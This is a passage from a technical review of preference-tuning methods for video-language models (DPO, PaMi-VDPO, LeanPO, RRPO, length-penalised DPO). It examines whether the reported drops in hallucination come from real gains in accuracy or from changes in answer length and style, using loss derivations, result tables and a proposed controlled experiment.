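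*Beneath the Scores* reports results for five systems on both *VideoHallucer* question pairs and *ARGUS* video descriptions. Video-R1, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both. It got 42.6% of pairs right, compared with 49.6%, and its hallucination cost was 66%, compared with 51%. EVA got fewer pairs right than Video-R1 (39.1%) but had a lower hallucination cost (53%). A model's score on question pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict how often it makes false claims when describing a video.

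A model may choose the correct answer without relying on the right part of the video. The same study checked the evidence behind correct answers about long videos and found that between 42% and 65% of those answers were not supported by the video.

PLLaVA's flat score on pairs therefore doesn't prove that its higher judge scores with the Hound recipe came only from style. The tuning could have made its free-text answers more accurate without making it better at rejecting misleading questions. To check this, an evaluator could turn the claims in each version's free-text answers into yes-or-no questions and have people answer them while watching the video.

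## Training experiments that hold answer style constant

The tests so far examine a model after tuning, when its style and accuracy may have changed together. Researchers can also change the training itself, using preference pairs whose two sides don't differ in length or wording. Such pairs can't directly teach the model to write longer or smoother answers, so any gain needs another explanation.

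### How ordinary DPO can teach length

The log-ratio $h(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum with one term for each token of the answer, including the token that ends it:

$$h(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\mathcal{V},x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid\mathcal{V},x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

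Suppose an SFT model has a 50% chance of stopping after each sentence, and that in some pair the preferred answer has three sentences and the rejected answer has one. Leaving the words aside, the model reaches exactly three sentences with probability $0.5\times0.5\times0.5=0.125$ and exactly one with probability 0.5. Now let training cut the chance of stopping to 25% and change nothing else. The two probabilities become $0.75\times0.75\times0.25\approx0.141$ and 0.25, so

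$$h(y_w)=\log\frac{0.141}{0.125}\approx0.12,\qquad h(y_l)=\log\frac{0.25}{0.5}\approx-0.69$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.653 as the average answer grows from two sentences to four, but the model learns nothing about the video.

Longer answers also contribute more terms to the sum. If training makes every token in both answers 10% more likely, $h$ rises by 5.7 for a 60-token answer and by 1.9 for a 20-token one. When the longer answer is preferred, this difference alone lowers the loss.

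The same loss rewards stopping early when the preferred answer is shorter. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) saw this in *When Prompts Override Vision* with an image model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They made pairs of image descriptions in which the prompt for only one of the two included a hint about which objects were present. The preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. After training on these description pairs alone, the model wrote captions more than 70% shorter than before. The example caption in the paper contains no hallucination but leaves out much of the scene.

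### PaMi-VDPO: the same answer with two videos

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, worried that ordinary DPO might teach a model linguistic style instead of agreement with the video. Their basic method, VDPO, keeps one answer $y$ and pairs it with the original video $\mathcal{V}$ and an altered copy $\mathcal{V}'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y\mid\mathcal{V})-h(y\mid\mathcal{V}')\,]\big)$$

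Training lowers this loss by making the answer more likely with the right video than with the wrong one. To see what happens to style, split the log-ratio into a part $s(y)$ that is the same whatever the video and a part $g(y,\mathcal{V})$ that depends on it:

$$h(y\mid\mathcal{V})-h(y\mid\mathcal{V}')=[s(y)+g(y,\mathcal{V})]-[s(y)+g(y,\mathcal{V}')]=g(y,\mathcal{V})-g(y,\mathcal{V}')$$

A general preference for long answers is part of $s(y)$, so it cancels. In the stopping example, a three-sentence answer gains 0.12 with both videos, so the loss stays at 0.693.

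The altered video has to make the answer wrong, and whether it does depends on the question. Shuffling the onion clip changes the correct answer to "What happens after the woman chops the onion?" but not to "What is she chopping?", so training on the second question penalises a correct answer. PaMi-VDPO therefore uses two altered clips per question, typically a shuffled copy and another part of the same long video, and gives more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. The weights add up to 1, so $s(y)$ still cancels.

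Ding and colleagues compared the training methods on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using about 10,000 examples. For VDPO, they used a single altered clip chosen without regard to the question.

| Further training | VideoHallucer pairs | EventHallusion, yes or no | EventHallusion, judged descriptions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 61.3% | 33.2% | 67.0% |
| SFT | 50.1% | 66.0% | 30.7% | 68.0% |
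| Ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 69.9% | 31.7% | 67.6% |
| VDPO | 51.1% | 67.2% | 32.7% | 65.9% |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8% | 67.9% | 38.5% | 68.2% |

Only the descriptions involve a judge, GPT-4o. The general column averages three multiple-choice tests. The paper doesn't report answer lengths.

VDPO's gain on *VideoHallucer* seems to come mostly from answering no more often, since its accuracy fell by 8.6 points on basic questions and rose by 7.1 on misleading ones. PaMi-VDPO lost only 1.3 points on basic questions and gained 9.1 on misleading ones, which answering no more often can't explain.

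With the first base model, ordinary DPO did better than PaMi-VDPO on *EventHallusion*'s yes-or-no questions, while PaMi-VDPO had its largest lead, 6.8 points or about 20 of the 302 descriptions, on the part where a judge reads free text. With a second base model, LongVA-7B, ordinary DPO again led on the yes-or-no questions, by 74.6% to 72.9%, and trailed on the descriptions, by 25.9% to 34.8%. If ordinary DPO had mainly taught style, the pattern should have been the reverse, with ordinary DPO comparing best on the judged descriptions.

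Those descriptions could still have scored higher because of their length. For a video of a man asleep on a gym floor, the PaMi-VDPO model wrote about 170 words, including a remark on the importance of hydration, and GPT-4o accepted the description because it mentions a person lying down and resting. Ordinary DPO's description had the man stretching, which is wrong. One example can't show how often the extra words helped.

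The comparison with ordinary DPO does not isolate style either, because the two methods differ in their answers and labelling as well as in whether style can affect the loss. For the DPO pairs, GPT-4o graded the model's own answers on relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the researchers used answers graded above 4 as the preferred answers and those graded below 3 as the rejected ones. PaMi-VDPO instead trains on answers from existing datasets.

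A cleaner comparison changed only the altered clips used to train PaMi-VDPO and kept the answers the same. Hallucination results improved by 5.3 points when the altered clips resembled the original, but by only 0.2 when they were obviously different. Exposure to the answers is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gain. The control is imperfect, because the obviously different clips drove the loss down quickly and left the model with little to learn from.

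Ding and colleagues also trained LLaVA-OneVision on the LLaVA-Hound pairs. Ordinary DPO scored 50.3% on *VideoHallucer* pairs, 66.6% on *EventHallusion*'s yes-or-no questions and 34.8% on its descriptions, all higher than the base model. PaMi-VDPO, trained on the same data, scored only 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than ordinary DPO. Removing style from the loss made little difference here, and ordinary DPO had already improved scores that better wording can't raise.

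### LeanPO: average likelihood in place of a sum

In Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEANPO*, the reward for an answer is its average log-likelihood per token, with no reference model:

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\mathcal{V},x,y_{<t})$$

Training then widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues introduced the average because of a problem in DPO training, not because of judges. The preferred answer often becomes less likely along with the rejected one, and they found that this drop was steeper for a video model than for a text model.

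Averaging removes one of the two length effects. If every token becomes 10% more likely, the reward rises equally for a 60-token answer and a 20-token answer. But the model can still learn when to stop from the pairs. In the stopping example, with ten tokens to a sentence, the lower chance of stopping raises the preferred answer's average by about 0.004 and lowers the rejected answer's by about 0.069. The incentive to write more remains, but it is weaker than under the sum.

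LeanPO's data could add to that incentive. For each preferred answer, the model receives the correct answer as a hint, drafts a response, and then revises it under an instruction to "enrich your answer". For each rejected answer, it receives an altered video and no hint, and it doesn't revise its response. The preferred answers may therefore be fuller as well as more accurate, but the paper doesn't report the lengths of the paired answers or of the tuned model's answers.

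Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with several losses on the same pairs, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. SimPO in the table is an earlier method that also averages over tokens. Video-MME and LongVideoBench are multiple-choice, while DREAM-1K uses a GPT model to score descriptions.

| Loss | Pairs | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | DREAM-1K F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
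| No further training | – | 38.8% | 40.1% | 23.3 |
| DPO | LLaVA-Hound | 41.4% | 42.0% | 19.0 |
| SimPO | LLaVA-Hound | 39.6% | 40.9% | 26.1 |
| DPO | LeanPO's | 42.4% | 43.0% | 26.3 |
| SimPO | LeanPO's | 42.6% | 43.5% | 26.1 |
| LeanPO | LeanPO's | 43.6% | 44.0% | 26.5 |

With LeanPO's pairs, ordinary DPO did nearly as well as the averaged losses. LeanPO trained on the LLaVA-Hound pairs scored 41.5% on Video-MME, compared with 41.4% for DPO. So the choice of pairs accounts for more of the multiple-choice gain than averaging does.

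Results differed on DREAM-1K, where ordinary DPO on the LLaVA-Hound pairs lowered the F1 score by 4.3 points and SimPO raised it by 2.8. DPO still improved multiple-choice accuracy, so the judged result, if anything, understated the improvement in understanding. A change in length could explain the F1 drop if it led the model to leave out events or invent more of them. The researchers don't report precision, recall or description lengths for that run.

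Precision and recall are available for LeanPO. On LLaVA-NeXT-Video, precision rose from 31.1% to 34.6% and recall from 18.6% to 21.5%, so the descriptions covered more events and a larger share of the events they described were correct. On LLaVA-Video, a stronger model, recall rose from 29.9% to 32.4% while precision fell slightly, from 33.6% to 33.5%, so the F1 gain came entirely from covering more events.

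In one published example, the base model describes a rider in about 131 words and wrongly mentions a dirt bike and the sound of its engine. LeanPO's description is nearly the same length, about 136 words, and correctly identifies a mountain bike. Both contain plenty of filler about excitement and challenging terrain.

### RRPO: rewards only for the phrases that differ

Two long answers may disagree about one fact, yet DPO raises or lowers the probability of every token in them. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, a NeurIPS paper, restrict the reward to the phrases in which the answers differ. Their method, RRPO, uses the loss

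$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(y_i^+)-h(y_i^-)\big]\Big)+\alpha\,D(y^+)$$

where $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the correct and incorrect versions of phrase $i$, and $N$ is the number of differing phrases. If the preferred answer is "She tips the onion into a pan" and the rejected one is "She tips the onion into a bowl", only "pan" and "bowl" count towards the first term. The decision to stop doesn't count, and neither does any wording that the two answers share.

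The term $D(y^+)$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's, summed over the whole preferred answer, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Sarkar and Etemad warn that without this term, a model could raise its reward by producing the right key words in short, incomplete answers. The term also discourages drift in length and phrasing, so RRPO both leaves style out of the reward and restrains it directly.

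The researchers also show that the largest possible training step grows with the number of rewarded tokens. For DPO, the size of the gradient is at most

$$\beta M\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)$$

where $M$ is the largest gradient that any single token can contribute. For two 60-token answers that differ in one three-token phrase, the limit is $120\,\beta M$ under DPO and $6\,\beta M$ under RRPO's first term. Long answers can therefore move the model much further under DPO, though these are upper limits and not typical sizes.

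Sarkar and Etemad built the pairs by showing each model a video with shuffled frames and a quarter to a half of each frame masked, and keeping its answer only if it was wrong. GPT-4o-mini checked the open-ended answers. For long answers, it also rewrote the correct answer with the model's errors inserted, so that both answers in the pair had the same structure. Of these video methods, this one comes closest to matching length.

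The ablation on the video model LongVU-7B uses four fixed-format tests, so no judge grades the results. The researchers don't report answer lengths. Ordinary DPO raised the score on *VideoHallucer* pairs from 39.2% to 40.9%. RRPO without the drift term scored 39.1%, no better than the untuned model, while the version with the drift term but without the phrase-level reward scored 43.0%. On this test, limiting how far the model drifted helped more than rewarding only the disputed phrases. Without the drift term, the phrase-level reward still raised Video-MME from 56.2% to 57.4%, compared with 56.6% for DPO.

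### Penalising length or matching it

Length-penalised DPO leaves the pairs alone and corrects the loss. The version from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, often called RDPO, adds the difference in length to the number inside the logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and a preferred answer 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 0.4. Length then accounts for part of the preference in the loss, so the first training step on that pair is about 20% weaker than without the term. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens shorter, the step is about 20% stronger.

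There appear to be no published results for this loss on video answers. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) tested it on image descriptions in *Context Blindness in DPO*, with mixed results. About 2.9% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated, the same as with SimPO. But 38.7% of descriptions contained at least one hallucination, compared with 17.8% for SimPO and no more than 17.5% for ordinary DPO with the same kind of captioned data. Descriptions that name more objects would produce this pattern, though that would be odd for a length penalty. The comparison doesn't include lengths, so it isn't clear whether that happened.

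Ko and colleagues also measured how much each model's preference for the correct answer weakened when they removed a helpful caption from the input. The preference barely changed in models trained with DPO, SimPO or length-penalised DPO. Correcting for length didn't make the models rely more on the caption, although they may have relied on the image, which they still had.

Matching answer lengths deals with the problem before training. Khayatan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this after their model's captions shrank. In the first, they gave the model accurate hints for the preferred description and false hints for the rejected one. In the second, they took a finished description, replaced a sentence with a claim about an absent object, and had the model complete the text from there.

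| How the pairs were made | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint for one description | 95 tokens | 185 tokens |
| Hints for both | 106 tokens | 103 tokens |
| False sentence inserted | 173 tokens | 172 tokens |

In the researchers' example, models trained on either kind of matched pair wrote captions closer in length to the original, named more of the objects in the scene and still avoided the original's false claims. Caption length evidently depended on the training pairs and was not an unavoidable result of reducing hallucination.

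Making the answers equally long still leaves other cues. The inserted sentences start with stock phrases such as "The image shows", so a model could learn to avoid those phrases instead of the false objects that follow them.

The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of length matching either, because the final training set mixes all three kinds of description pair with other questions. After training, the share of Qwen2-VL's captions with a hallucinated object fell by more than a third, from 37.8% to 23.4%. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell by only about a tenth, from 6.6% to 5.9%. The tuned model probably named fewer objects per caption, so part of the improvement may still come from saying less.

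### What a gain from style-neutral training implies

Training can change a model's style even when the loss gives no credit for style. In PaMi-VDPO, style changes cancel out of the loss only if they are the same for every video. The original videos are always on the preferred side during training, so a model could learn to write in the style of the training answers only when a video looks normal rather than scrambled. Every test video looks normal, so the new style would appear throughout the test. Controlling one trait can also shift the reward to another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their text model became more confident.

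Both PaMi-VDPO and ordinary DPO improved on *VideoHallucer* pairs, where wording doesn't raise the score, so PaMi-VDPO's higher scores don't show that ordinary DPO's gains were stylistic. PaMi-VDPO may simply have had more useful training examples.

Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) show in *VideoPASTA* how much the examples matter when the loss stays the same. They used ordinary DPO, with no control for length, on about 7,000 pairs whose rejected answers contain deliberate errors about positions, the order of events or continuity between scenes. Across four base models and seven mostly multiple-choice tests, all 28 scores rose. Training on the LLaVA-Hound pairs instead lowered 23 of the 28. SFT on the preferred answers alone changed little, so most of the gain seems to come from the contrast with the errors.

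The training set-up also affects scores. Kulkarni and Fazli found that training on the LLaVA-Hound pairs lowered LLaVA-OneVision's scores on NExT-QA, Video-MME and TempCompass by 1.2 to 1.3 points. Ding and colleagues used the same pairs and base model, and their average on those three tests rose by 0.3 points. When a style-neutral method and ordinary DPO are tested in separate papers, a difference of a point or two could therefore come from the training settings.

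A direct experiment would start from one SFT model and one set of videos and questions, and vary only the pairs:

| Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Differ in truth only | Accurate, 40 words | One false claim, 40 words |
| Differ in length only | Accurate, 80 words | Same claims, 40 words |
| Differ in both | Accurate, 80 words | One false claim, 40 words |

The same judge would grade all three tuned models, and people would check the models' claims against the videos. If training on the length-only pairs raised the pass rate by 6 points without reducing false claims, an 8-point gain from ordinary pairs would seem to come mostly from style. If it raised the pass rate by only 1 point, length would explain little of that 8-point gain. No one appears to have published this experiment for video, although GPT-4o-mini already does similar rewriting for RRPO's pairs.
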